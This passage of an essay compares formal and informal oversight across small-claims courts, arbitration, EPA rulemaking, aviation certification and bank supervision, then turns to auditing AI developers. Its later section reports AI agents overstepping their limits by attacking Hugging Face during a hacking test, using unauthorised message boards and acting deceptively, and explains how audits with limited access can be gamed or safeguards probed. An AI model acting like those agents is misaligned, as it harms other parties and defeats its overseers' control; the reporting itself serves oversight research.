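which gives the builder zero. If the defendant has already admitted part of the debt, a compromise is easier to reach and he is readier to pay, whichever procedure he goes through.

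Vidmar studied 203 contested cases in London, Ontario, where a referee first met the parties for up to half an hour to try to settle the case. When defendants admitted part of the debt, 38 percent of cases settled at that meeting, compared with 11 percent when they denied owing anything. By his measure, claimants won an average of 41 percent of the disputed amount. Tenants suing landlords did about as well as landlords suing tenants, and the same was true of consumers and businesses suing each other. Neither having a lawyer nor being a repeat player was associated with better results.

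This is some of the best evidence against the view that strong parties usually win, but Lempert pointed out to Vidmar that businesses may sue everyone who owes them money, while individuals sue only when they feel sure of winning. If so, businesses would be bringing weaker cases, and equal success would hide a large bias in their favour. The businesses in these contested cases were also small, with a median of about five employees. In the court's records for the first four months of 1980, 54 percent of all claims ended in a default judgment, so a comparison of contested cases leaves out the people least able to defend themselves, along with those who had no defence.

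In *The Relative Significance of Disputing Forum and Dispute Characteristics*, McEwen and Maiman (1986) reanalyzed Vidmar's data to separate the two explanations, the forum and the characteristics of the dispute. A compromise here is any result that gives a claimant some, but not all, of what is in dispute.

| Ontario cases | Mediated | Tried |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise, when the defendant admitted part of the debt | 73% | 31% |
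| Compromise, when the defendant denied it all | 42% | 22% |
| Defendant paid at least something, having admitted part | 93% | 84% |
| Defendant paid at least something, having denied it all | 100% | 48% |

Both explanations are partly true. Cases in which part of the debt was admitted ended in compromise more often, but the forum still made a large difference among similar cases. The most striking contrast is in the last row, though the 100 percent there is based on only eight mediated cases. In Maine, where McEwen and Maiman did their own research, some cases went straight to trial because no mediator was available, so choice of forum explains less of the difference there. They found nearly the same payment rates as in Ontario.

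A later study, *Mediation and Adjudication in the Small Claims Court* (Wissler, 1995), came closer to a fair test. Wissler interviewed 281 people from four courts around Boston. Some had settled in mediation, some had gone only to trial, and some had gone to trial after mediation failed. The third group is useful because its members experienced both procedures. They rated the fairness of the mediation at 4.4 out of 5 and of the trial at 3.4, even though the mediation had not produced a settlement. People who chose mediation also looked much like people who chose trial on about fifty characteristics, including age, income and how the parties knew each other.

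When Wissler held the defendant's admissions constant, mediated cases were still more likely than tried cases to end with the claimant getting between a quarter and three quarters of the claim. The admissions made no significant difference once she controlled for the procedure. Her sample of people who had gone only to trial was poor, because she reached only 16 percent of them in two of the courts. But the findings from three places agree well enough to conclude that the forum affects the result.

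It is unclear whether this helps the weaker side, because none of these researchers knew who deserved to win. A compromise, like the equal splits in Block and Parker's experiment, helps a claimant who can't prove a good claim and hurts one who can. Wissler found that mediation was more popular than trial only among people who had lost. This may be because mediators treat losers more gently, or because losers in mediation lose less.

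The clearest benefit of mediation for a weak claimant is that she is more likely to be paid. According to Resolution Systems Institute's *Small Claims*, a collection of research summaries, defendants in Maine paid in full after 71 percent of mediated settlements and 34 percent of trials. At those rates, ignoring partial payments, a $500 settlement is worth about $350 to her and a $700 judgment about $240. Some of the difference probably reflects how willing the defendants already were to pay, as in the Manhattan courts that Galanter cited. When mediation failed and the case went to trial, 53 percent of defendants paid in full, which suggests either that attempting mediation helped or that defendants who were more willing to pay were more likely to try it.

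Informal procedures also differed in how much they drew on the law. Ontario's referees often discussed how a judge would probably decide, and parties sometimes addressed them as "Your Honor". Albuquerque's mediators were instructed not to discuss likely rulings. One of Fiss's concerns about settlement was that a claimant may not know what her case is worth. She would learn something about that from Ontario's referees, but very little from Albuquerque's mediators. Nobody has compared the two procedures directly, and Vidmar didn't report results by ethnicity, so it remains a guess that discussing the likely ruling would have narrowed Albuquerque's gap.

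### An eviction board in Hawaii

All of these studies treat an informal procedure as fixed. Lempert (1989), in *The Dynamics of Informal Procedure*, followed one informal tribunal for thirty years and found that its results changed greatly while its hearings stayed almost the same.

Hawaii's public housing authority could evict a tenant only with an order from its eviction board. Most cases were about unpaid rent. The tenant and the board members sat at opposite ends of a long table in a plain room and discussed what had gone wrong, usually for at least twenty minutes. Under ordinary landlord-tenant law, the authority was entitled to evict anyone who still owed rent at the hearing, but the board could give the tenant a second chance.

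From 1957 to 1959 the board consisted of three officials of the authority, who ordered eviction at the first hearing in 8 of 17 rent cases. Citizen volunteers then took over. For their first six months, the official who had chaired the old board presented cases to them, and they tended to look to him for guidance. After he moved on they became far more lenient, ordering eviction in 8 of 160 rent cases between 1960 and mid-1969. They came to treat a second chance as the rule, and some voted for it even when they expected the tenant never to pay.

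By 1984 and 1985 the volunteers were evicting 35 percent of tenants at the first hearing, not counting those who failed to appear. In 1987 eviction was almost certain for anyone who still owed rent, although a tenant who then paid the whole debt could appeal and expect to stay. Larger debts don't explain the change, because even among tenants who owed more than three months' rent, the share the board evicted rose from 4 percent in 1966–74 to 80 percent in 1984–85.

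The people at the hearings had changed. Under pressure from federal officials to collect more rent, the authority created a full-time post for someone to present its cases, trained the volunteers and considered the views of new ones when choosing them. A lawyer who took the post in 1984 told the board in case after case that its job was to decide whether the tenant had broken the lease, and that mercy was a matter for the appeal. He was a repeat player, and by then only about one tenant in a hundred had a lawyer at the hearing. Nobody had written down the rule about second chances, so members who wanted to keep it had no text to cite.

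For about twenty years, informality gave poor tenants much more than the law required. A court that applied the ordinary rules could have evicted them all along. But their protection depended on a shared habit, which the stronger party could change because it was there every week. Tenants in 1987 had much the same friendly conversation as tenants in 1969 and may well have believed that it could prevent their eviction.

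Even in the lenient years, some tenants never reached the board. Housing managers resented the board's questions about how they had treated tenants, and several sent official-looking notices implying that the tenant had to leave. One boasted that he had "evicted" seventeen tenants in a row in such ways without a hearing. Another let a colleague's tenants believe on the telephone that he was the board's chairman. When Lempert asked whether he would have impersonated a judge, he said no, because the board had less prestige than a judge.

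Lempert had no ordinary court to compare the board with, and he accepted that one case can't prove that informality made the board easier to change. The authority could also have repealed a written rule, but it would have had to do so openly, and tenants' lawyers could have objected. An auditor that has an unwritten understanding with a developer's safety team is in a similar position to the 1960s tenants. The arrangement may be generous, but it can disappear when the developer appoints someone new to deal with auditors.

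### Who wins in high courts

Win rates by type of party seem a simpler way to test whether strength decides cases. In the American federal appeals that Lempert discussed elsewhere, the government did best and individuals worst, as Galanter's theory would suggest. High courts don't always follow that order. In *Resource Inequalities and Litigation Outcomes in the Philippine Supreme Court*, Haynie (1994) found that weaker parties did better than stronger ones. Sheehan, Mishler and Songer (1992) found that the parties' resources explained little about who won in the US Supreme Court once they accounted for the justices' ideology. Haynie, Sheehan and Kirk Randazzo later studied the question in high courts in several countries in *Does Privilege Prevail?* (2024).

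High courts are poorly suited to studying the effects of poverty, because most poor litigants give up before reaching them. Those who remain often have an organisation paying for good lawyers. As Galanter observed, repeat players can also settle the cases they expect to lose, which raises their win rate in the rest. The court may also choose which appeals to hear, and judges who want to correct an injustice will choose cases in which the weaker side deserves to win. Because high courts are all highly formal, their win rates can show whether strong parties win under formal rules, but not whether those parties would win more often without such rules.

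### Repeat employers in arbitration

Repeat players can be studied more closely in arbitration, because an employer may bring repeated disputes before the same small group of private decision-makers. Bingham (1997) found in *Employment Arbitration: The Repeat Player Effect* that employees did worse against employers that used arbitration repeatedly than against those that used it once. In *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration*, Colvin (2011) examined records that a California law required the American Arbitration Association to publish. Employees won about a fifth of the cases that arbitrators decided. They did worse against repeat employers, and worse still when the employer had previously appeared before the same arbitrator.

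An arbitrator who hopes for more work has a reason to please the side that will be choosing arbitrators again. If that explains the finding, it resembles the false readings in Gujarat, where the polluter picked the auditor. But large employers also tend to have personnel departments that settle the strongest complaints early, which leaves weaker ones for the arbitrator. And an employer that has won before a particular arbitrator may pick him again because he already leaned its way. Only early settlement would make the low win rate fairly harmless, and win rates alone can't distinguish the three explanations. Assigning arbitrators at random, as the Gujarat experiment did with auditors, would at least show how much the choice of arbitrator matters.

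### Formal courts in 109 countries

The broadest evidence against formality comes from a comparison of legal systems in 109 countries. For *Courts*, Djankov, La Porta and colleagues (2003) asked lawyers in each country how a court would evict a tenant for not paying rent and how it would collect on a bounced cheque. They scored each country's procedure for formality, for example by whether the parties needed lawyers and had to argue in writing, and by how closely the law regulated evidence. Countries with more formal procedures had slower courts and more corruption. According to surveys, their courts were also less consistent, less honest and less fair.

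This finding gives serious reason to doubt that more procedure means more protection, but it is a correlation between countries that differ in many other ways. A government that doesn't trust its judges may add rules to restrain them, in which case bad courts would be causing formality. Djankov and colleagues tried to address this by using the origins of each country's legal system, which many countries inherited from a colonial power rather than designing it to suit their judges. That helps, but colonial powers left behind much else that could affect a court, including how they trained officials and what those officials expected to get away with.

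The score also combines parts of formality that might have opposite effects. A requirement to hire a lawyer shuts out people who can't afford one, whereas a duty to give reasons costs the parties nothing and may help the loser appeal. You can't tell from a high total which requirement is slowing the court down.

The two test cases also assume that the claimant is in the right, so any extra step can only delay a correct result. In the eviction case, the landlord wants speed. A court that takes a year to remove a tenant serves him badly, but it gives the tenant a year to find the rent or another home. An AI regulator that needed a court order to stop the release of a dangerous model would be in the landlord's position, and the developer, like the tenant, would have reason to welcome every extra step.

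## Records of regulation in environmental policy, aviation and banking

In American environmental policy, aviation and banking, regulators have dealt with better-informed companies both formally and informally, sometimes over the same decision.

### Who talked to the agency about toxic air

The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit toxic emissions from each kind of industrial plant, based on what the cleanest existing plants achieve. To set these limits, the EPA has to know how facilities such as boat factories and coke ovens work, and it gets much of that information from the companies that run them.

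The agency first drafts a rule in a mostly informal stage, with few restrictions on whom it talks to. The later stages are formal. The agency publishes the draft and takes comments from anyone, usually for 60 to 90 days. It must consider the comments before it issues the final rule, which opponents can challenge in court.

*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) traces 90 of these rules, issued between 1994 and 2009, through every stage. Law students used the EPA's index of documents for each rule to count letters, calls, meetings and comments, and noted who was behind each one.

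| Stage | Industry | Public-interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the draft, average per rule | 84 | 0.7 |
| Comments on the published draft, average per rule | 35 | 2.4 |
| Rules with a known petition or lawsuit afterwards (20 in all) | 9 | 4 (and 7 filed jointly with industry) |

Before the draft, the EPA also averaged 86 written exchanges per rule with companies that it had formally asked for information. Wagner and colleagues report that industry's informal contacts outnumbered those of public-interest groups by 170 to one or more, but their averages imply about 120 to one. In the comment period, the ratio was about 15 to one. Industry commented on every rule, while public-interest groups commented on fewer than half.

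Industry's lead was thus smaller in the formal stages, though it never disappeared. Formality may not be the reason, because groups with little money can save it for the few rules they care about most, which would make the two sides look more equal in court. Lawsuits also corrected few rules. In *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings*, a follow-up on the same 90 rules, Wagner found that courts reviewed only 8 percent of them.

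To see whether comments mattered, the students read the EPA's explanation of each final rule. For the average rule, the EPA discussed 22 significant issues that commenters had raised and made 13 changes. Of these changes, 83 percent weakened the rule, for example by dropping a requirement. Rules with more industry comments had more weakening changes. The EPA rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

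These figures are less exact than the counts of contacts. The students often disagreed about how to classify changes, especially the few that favoured public-interest groups, and they assumed that industry had asked for every weakening change. They also couldn't measure how much a change mattered, although fewer than a fifth of the changes concerned only deadlines or paperwork. Weakening a rule can also improve it. If a draft required a filter that doesn't fit the kilns in use, the kiln owners would be right to object.

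The EPA may also have made its drafts too strict on purpose, expecting industry to bargain them down. Wagner and colleagues doubt this, because a court considers each objection separately and gives an agency no credit for compromising with industry. They also point out that environmental groups won five of the six cases that had reached a judgment. That suggests some final rules were too weak, though the groups presumably chose to challenge rules they expected to defeat in court.

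Public-interest groups were much more successful at making the EPA act at all. Congress had set deadlines for the rules, and the EPA issued 73 percent of them under court orders to meet a deadline. Wagner and colleagues believe that public-interest groups brought nearly all of these lawsuits. The lawsuits were cheap because a group had to prove only that the law set a deadline and that the EPA had missed it. A deadline therefore gives a poor party a formal right that it can afford to enforce. But a hurried agency may depend even more on the companies for information, so the lawsuits may have sped up the rules but also weakened them.

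### How a right to comment becomes a flood

Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, argued that an open comment period can disadvantage the outsiders it appears to protect. She uses "information capture" to mean gaining control over a regulator's decisions through an excess of information. It can happen even when officials are honest and determined to resist pressure, and even when nobody intends it.

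A company can generally challenge a rule in court only on points that someone raised specifically during the comment period, so its lawyers raise every point they can think of, with documents to support each one. There is no limit on how much anyone can send, and the agency has to consider all of it. A court may overturn the rule if the agency leaves a serious objection unanswered, so the agency protects itself by writing a longer explanation, which gives the lawyers more to criticise. In one case with more than 10,000 pages of material, a federal appeals court called the record a "sump".

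A small environmental group can't keep up with this. If it stops commenting, it also loses the right to sue, and the agency then has less reason to worry about its views. Wagner and colleagues describe a rule on wood preserving that drew comments from 267 individuals and groups. Only three groups took part in the court case that followed. Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund had won concessions in the comment period but stayed out of the litigation, which undid some of those concessions.

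The formal rules also encourage informal bargaining. An agency that changes its published draft too much may have to start the comment period again, so it has good reason to settle the important questions beforehand with the companies most likely to sue. The later formal stage probably prompted some of the 84 early contacts per rule. Abolishing it could reduce those contacts, but would also remove the only part of the process in which public-interest groups had much of a presence.

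Wagner would keep the right to comment but make people condense what they send. She also suggests appointing advocates for unrepresented interests, and having courts defer more to an agency when all sides took an active part in making the rule. Her argument draws on court decisions and earlier studies, and she did not measure how much the volume of material changes decisions. The air-toxics study doesn't measure this either, because it counted comments without recording their length. An average of about 43 comments per rule is not a large volume of material unless many of them were long and technical.

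### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor set off flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in March 2017.

The FAA doesn't have the staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so for more than fifty years it has relied on people in the industry to do some of the checking on its behalf. For the 737 MAX, these people were Boeing employees known as authorised representatives. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013 and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016. Delegation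 was meant to let company employees handle familiar, low-risk designs so that FAA engineers could concentrate on whatever was new or critical to safety.

MCAS was both, but the FAA's engineers did not examine it that way. The committee's investigators found several things that Boeing's representatives knew and apparently did not pass on:

- In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew about the test.
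- In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. A representative agreed to the plan.
- In 2015 and 2016, a representative asked inside Boeing what would happen if the single sensor that MCAS relied on failed, or if MCAS activated repeatedly. Both happened in the crashes.
- In 2017 and 2018, Boeing delivered aircraft in which a warning about conflicting sensor readings did not work. One representative knew.

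In March 2016, Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speed. Within hours, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who approved the request did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash.

Boeing had a formal duty to show that the aircraft met the rules, the FAA had to confirm it, and the representatives had to act for the FAA. Boeing broke one duty outright, because the approved design included the warning that didn't work. But the representatives often had no duty to report what they knew, including the ten-second test. The Department of Transportation OIG, the department's internal watchdog, concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The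 FAA could still formally refuse the certificate, but much of the real authority had moved to Boeing.

A duty to report might have led the representatives to disclose the test result, but they also had reasons to keep quiet. Like the auditors whom Gujarat's polluters paid, they depended on the company they were checking. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29 percent said they worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own engineers and sided with Boeing, including one about lightning protection on another aircraft. Better information from Boeing would not have helped in those cases, because the engineers had already found the problem.

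The FAA kept the 737 MAX on the ground until November 2020. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and limited how often it could activate, and the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and gives the FAA more say over which employees may act on its behalf. The law directly addresses the missing duty to report and, to some extent, the representatives' dependence on Boeing, although the company still pays them.

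The FAA also accepted all 14 recommendations from the Department of Transportation's inspector general, whose office lists two as still open. One concerns the rule for adding new technology to old aircraft models. The other would require the FAA group involved in pilot training to formally document its approvals and flight tests.

### Silicon Valley Bank's private warnings

Bank supervisors usually have better access to information than the FAA had at Boeing. Examiners can read a bank's books and question its managers. When they find a weakness, they normally send the bank a confidential warning, called a "matter requiring attention" or, if more urgent, a "matter requiring immediate attention". The bank is not allowed to make the warning public. If it doesn't fix the problem, supervisors can ask it to sign a private agreement and then issue a legally binding public order.

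Silicon Valley Bank, which mainly served technology companies and their investors, grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to more than $211 billion two years later. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94 percent of its deposits exceeded the government insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced a loss on the sale of bonds and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on March 10.

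The Federal Reserve published a critical account of its own conduct that April, the *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank*. Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, led the work. It includes a good deal of confidential material that supervisors normally never release, and shows that they had noticed many of the bank's weaknesses:

| Date | What supervisors did |
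|---|---|
| Late 2021 | Sent six warnings about how the bank managed its cash and prepared for withdrawals |
| May 2022 | Sent three warnings about its board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | Lowered its management rating and began preparing a private agreement |
| November 2022 | Sent a warning about how it modelled interest-rate risk |
| March 2023 | Had still not delivered the agreement when the bank failed |

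The bank had 31 open warnings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors had relied on private warnings about its cash for some sixteen months, and had spent more than seven of those months preparing an agreement that would also have been private. In examinations in 2020 and 2021, they had seen problems with how the bank managed interest-rate risk but had sent no warning about them.

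The review gives several reasons for the delay. Supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew. The bank moved to a different supervisory team when it became large enough for stricter oversight. The Federal Reserve had also loosened the requirements for banks of its size after Congress changed the law in 2018. Supervisors worked by consensus and kept gathering evidence when they already had enough to act.

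Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks, to meet a higher standard of proof and to show that they were giving banks due process. No written policy required this, and staff had picked it up from internal discussions and from watching their colleagues. The unwritten expectation made supervision slower and more like a legal proceeding. It gave the bank the protection of formal procedure, while depositors and investors still couldn't see the warnings.

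The case also weakens the idea that an overseer mainly needs more information. The supervisors knew enough to act sooner, even with incomplete information. A fixed deadline for turning an unresolved warning into a binding order might have helped. Publishing the warnings is riskier, because a public warning about a bank's cash could start the run that supervisors want to prevent.

### Investigations that follow disasters

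Long investigations usually follow failures, so these two cases can't show how often the same arrangements work. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification work on their own aircraft. American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. Heavy delegation was therefore compatible with an excellent safety record, at least for a time, and can't fully explain the 737 MAX crashes.

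Hindsight also makes warnings stand out. The House investigators received about 600,000 pages but knew which piece of software to look for, while an FAA engineer in 2016 would have seen a question about one sensor among thousands of others. The investigators also had their own interests. Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the House report, and the Federal Reserve was judging itself, although it criticized its own staff harshly. The inspector general's separate findings make the main points about the 737 MAX more credible.

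The lack of recorded successes is an even bigger problem for private warnings to banks, because when a bank fixes a weakness, the warning stays secret and outsiders never learn that it worked. This matters because American agencies have decided to send fewer of these warnings.

### New limits on bank warnings

In October 2025, two other federal bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, proposed a rule that would let examiners send a formal warning only if a bank was breaking a banking law or doing something that could reasonably be expected to cause material harm to its finances. Examiners could still raise smaller concerns, but only as suggestions the bank could ignore. In November 2025, the Federal Reserve published similar instructions, telling its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time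 on procedures and documentation.

Supporters say the old system gave examiners too much discretion. Examiners could warn a bank about the wording of a policy, and the bank had little choice but to comply, because the warning was secret and the same examiners would be back the next year. Earlier in 2025, the agencies had also moved to stop examiners from considering "reputational risk", which critics said had let officials press banks to drop unpopular but lawful customers. A long list of minor warnings can also distract both the bank and its examiners. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open warnings, yet the one about interest-rate risk came only four months before it failed.

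Opponents, including Barr, expect the changes to weaken supervision. Poor management usually appears before losses do, and by the time an examiner can show that material harm is likely, it may be too late to prevent it. In May 2022, the warnings about Silicon Valley Bank's board and risk management might have looked like complaints about procedure. The new standard also resembles the higher standard of proof that staff blamed for some of the delay.

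Both sides can cite the same bank because the standard depends on what an examiner can foresee. An examiner who understood the bank's bonds and depositors could have met the standard in 2022, and might have acted faster with fewer minor issues to follow up. One who saw only weak risk management might have been able only to make a suggestion. Still, the change puts more of the burden of proof on the supervisor, even though the bank usually knows more. Demougin and Fluet's model generally supports the opposite arrangement.

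The agencies could test the standard on their own past warnings. Examiners who don't know what happened next would decide which warnings the standard would have allowed, and the agencies would then check how many of the rest came before serious losses. Outsiders can't do this because the warnings are confidential.

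## Auditing of AI developers by agreement

A private auditor of an AI developer, unlike a bank examiner, sees only what the developer agrees to show it. Brundage and colleagues, who reviewed practice up to December 2025, found that most outside evaluators have the same access as ordinary users. A few can test a model early or see confidential material, but they work under private contracts that give the developer a lot of influence over when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the auditor can publish.

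Readers seldom learn the terms of these contracts. Developers publish reports called system cards with new models, and some of these mention outside evaluators without naming them or explaining how they ran their tests. Readers then can't tell whether a clean result came from a month of testing or an afternoon. Developers also often update a model after an assessment without asking the evaluator to test it again.

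### What each kind of access reveals

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) classifies access by which parts of a system the auditor can reach. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent. With black-box access, the auditor can only send requests and read the replies. If the model refuses every request, the auditor can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge, whether it has learned to refuse, or whether a separate filter is blocking its answers. The auditor also can't try every wording, and a developer that knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying problem.

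Grey-box access shows some of what happens inside the model, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. The auditor can use these to look for wordings that might get past a refusal. With white-box access, the auditor has full access to the model, including its weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. Software can then search efficiently for inputs that break the safeguards. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether a hidden ability appears. A developer can allow all this without letting the auditor copy the weights, an arrangement that Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access.

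Outside-the-box access gives the auditor records about the model, such as its training data, code and documentation, and the developer's test results. In the nerve-agent example, the auditor could look for chemistry papers in the training data and find out which tests the developer had already run. It could then spend its time on what those tests had missed.

Companies have argued against deeper access. In 2021, Google told the European Union that testing inputs and outputs would always be a better way to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated. They also concluded that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditor had.

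When they wrote, outside auditors of the leading models mostly had black-box access, sometimes with a few documents. According to Brundage and colleagues, some evaluators working with developers have since seen models' written reasoning and internal documents, but grey-box and white-box access remain very limited.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance to help readers judge how far they can rely on an audit. At each higher level, the auditor checks more for itself instead of taking it on trust.

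| Level | Length and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system with its filters on and off, and some internal documents | Most of what the company says about its systems and practices | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Several months; partial access to the insides of several systems, samples of logs, and staff interviews | That the parts it sampled are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving it | $1 million or more |
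| 3 | Several years; white-box access, constant monitoring and authority to look anywhere | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous; several separate teams, surprise inspections and checks on the hardware | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied encryption | Several million dollars a year |

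Suppose a developer reports that its model passed forty safety tests. A level 1 auditor reads the report and runs some tests of its own. A level 2 auditor also repeats some of the developer's tests and reads samples of the logs, so it may notice that the developer reported only the favourable runs. Either auditor could miss a whole model that the developer never mentioned, so the two lower levels are better at catching carelessness than deceit.

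Brundage and colleagues recommended that every developer of leading models meet level 1, the best of current practice, and that the most advanced developers soon meet level 2. In January 2026 they thought level 3 was very difficult at best and level 4 was not yet feasible.

They also warned that an audit that is right about one model can still be wrong about the company. A developer usually has many models at once, including research versions and internal tools with more freedom than the public product. In July 2026, a model of this kind was responsible for most of an attack on another company.

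### METR's investigation at OpenAI

OpenAI agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, when they were supposed to be taking a test of hacking skills. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse what the agents had done. Their findings appeared in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which also sets out the terms of the work in unusual detail.

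OpenAI and METR reached an agreement on July 29. Three investigators started work at OpenAI that evening and planned to finish two days later. Their seven questions included which models took part, what instructions the models had and whether they tried to hide their actions. Six resembled questions METR had already published for such cases. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

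The investigation excluded three topics from METR's published list: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its plans for fixing the problem. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13. By its own account, its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and they went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

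On the first visit, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts of what agents had done and thought. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of an intrusion. The investigators could ask for more material but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. When they wrote in their drafts that there were gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, which brought the total to six days. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

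From the additional material, METR learned that "PHASEONE" was the name of an agent that organised much of the work. Until the third visit, the investigators had thought it was a stage of one of the agents' projects. METR could also now check whether important transcripts were missing. It picked 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each, and concluded that it had the transcripts of the agents behind well over 95 percent of the messages.

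A cooperative relationship clearly helped, because if both sides had kept strictly to a two-day visit, METR would have had to publish only what it could learn from the first 285 transcripts. But OpenAI could have refused the extra visits, and METR would have had no one to appeal to.

METR still couldn't query the model behind about 95 percent of the agents, an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend for production. OpenAI had shut it down after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR therefore had a great deal of outside-the-box evidence about the model but not even black-box access to it. It could read what the agents had done, but it couldn't test whether they would do it again under different conditions.

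Six days was also far too little time for three people to read the material, since a single transcript often ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process. They relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of free access. About 5 percent of the agents in the incident were copies of this model. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR saw no sign that the model had lied, but could not rule it out.

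METR took no payment, but OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version. OpenAI allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in METR's private report, and cut some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR had secured the right to describe the scope and terms of its work, and it stated on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. This is a useful safeguard because readers at least know whether METR thinks something important is missing.

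OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response. METR stood by its conclusions but admitted, as in its earlier risk report, that its relations with developers had affected some judgment calls because it did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions that METR and Redwood's assessment informed the company's own analysis. METR did not see the report before publication, and the agreement did not cover checking it. A reader could easily assume that METR had endorsed the report.

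Some readers thought the arrangement was too weak to count as independent. In comments on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* posted on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that OpenAI could cut what it disliked and exclude METR from the next investigation, and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US agency for investigating transport accidents has. Others pointed out that OpenAI had let METR come back for more data, and that a limited outside report was much better than only the company's own.

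The critics are right that OpenAI had the power, but there is little sign that it used that power to hide the main findings, including that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The limits on scope probably did the public more harm than the redactions. METR had no mandate to find out whether a similar attack had happened before or what in the training had caused this one, which someone deciding whether to trust OpenAI's next model would want to know.

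METR has proposed that companies log such incidents systematically and that independent researchers investigate the serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If auditors could see the log, it would be harder for a developer to choose which incidents to tell them about.

### The White House Accord

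On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes four layers of control that each company should have:

- Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
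- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The Accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. According to its text, it might later make sense to turn these steps into law.

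The companies met administration officials on December 3 and agreed on dates, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company will aim to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance.

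The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before the standards have to be in place. A developer could sign a narrow contract in December and then adopt standards that fit the contract. It could also ask its new auditor to help design the controls, but the auditor would then be checking its own work.

As quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". Suppose a developer designs a filter to block requests that name a nerve agent, and it does so but lets through requests that describe the same chemical in other words. The filter is operating as intended, but the public is still at risk. To report that the design was poor, the auditor would need a contract with a wider scope.

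The auditor's report goes to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish it. Customers and officials could come to accept the layers as proof of safety, much as the judges Edelman studied accepted grievance offices as proof of fair treatment.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

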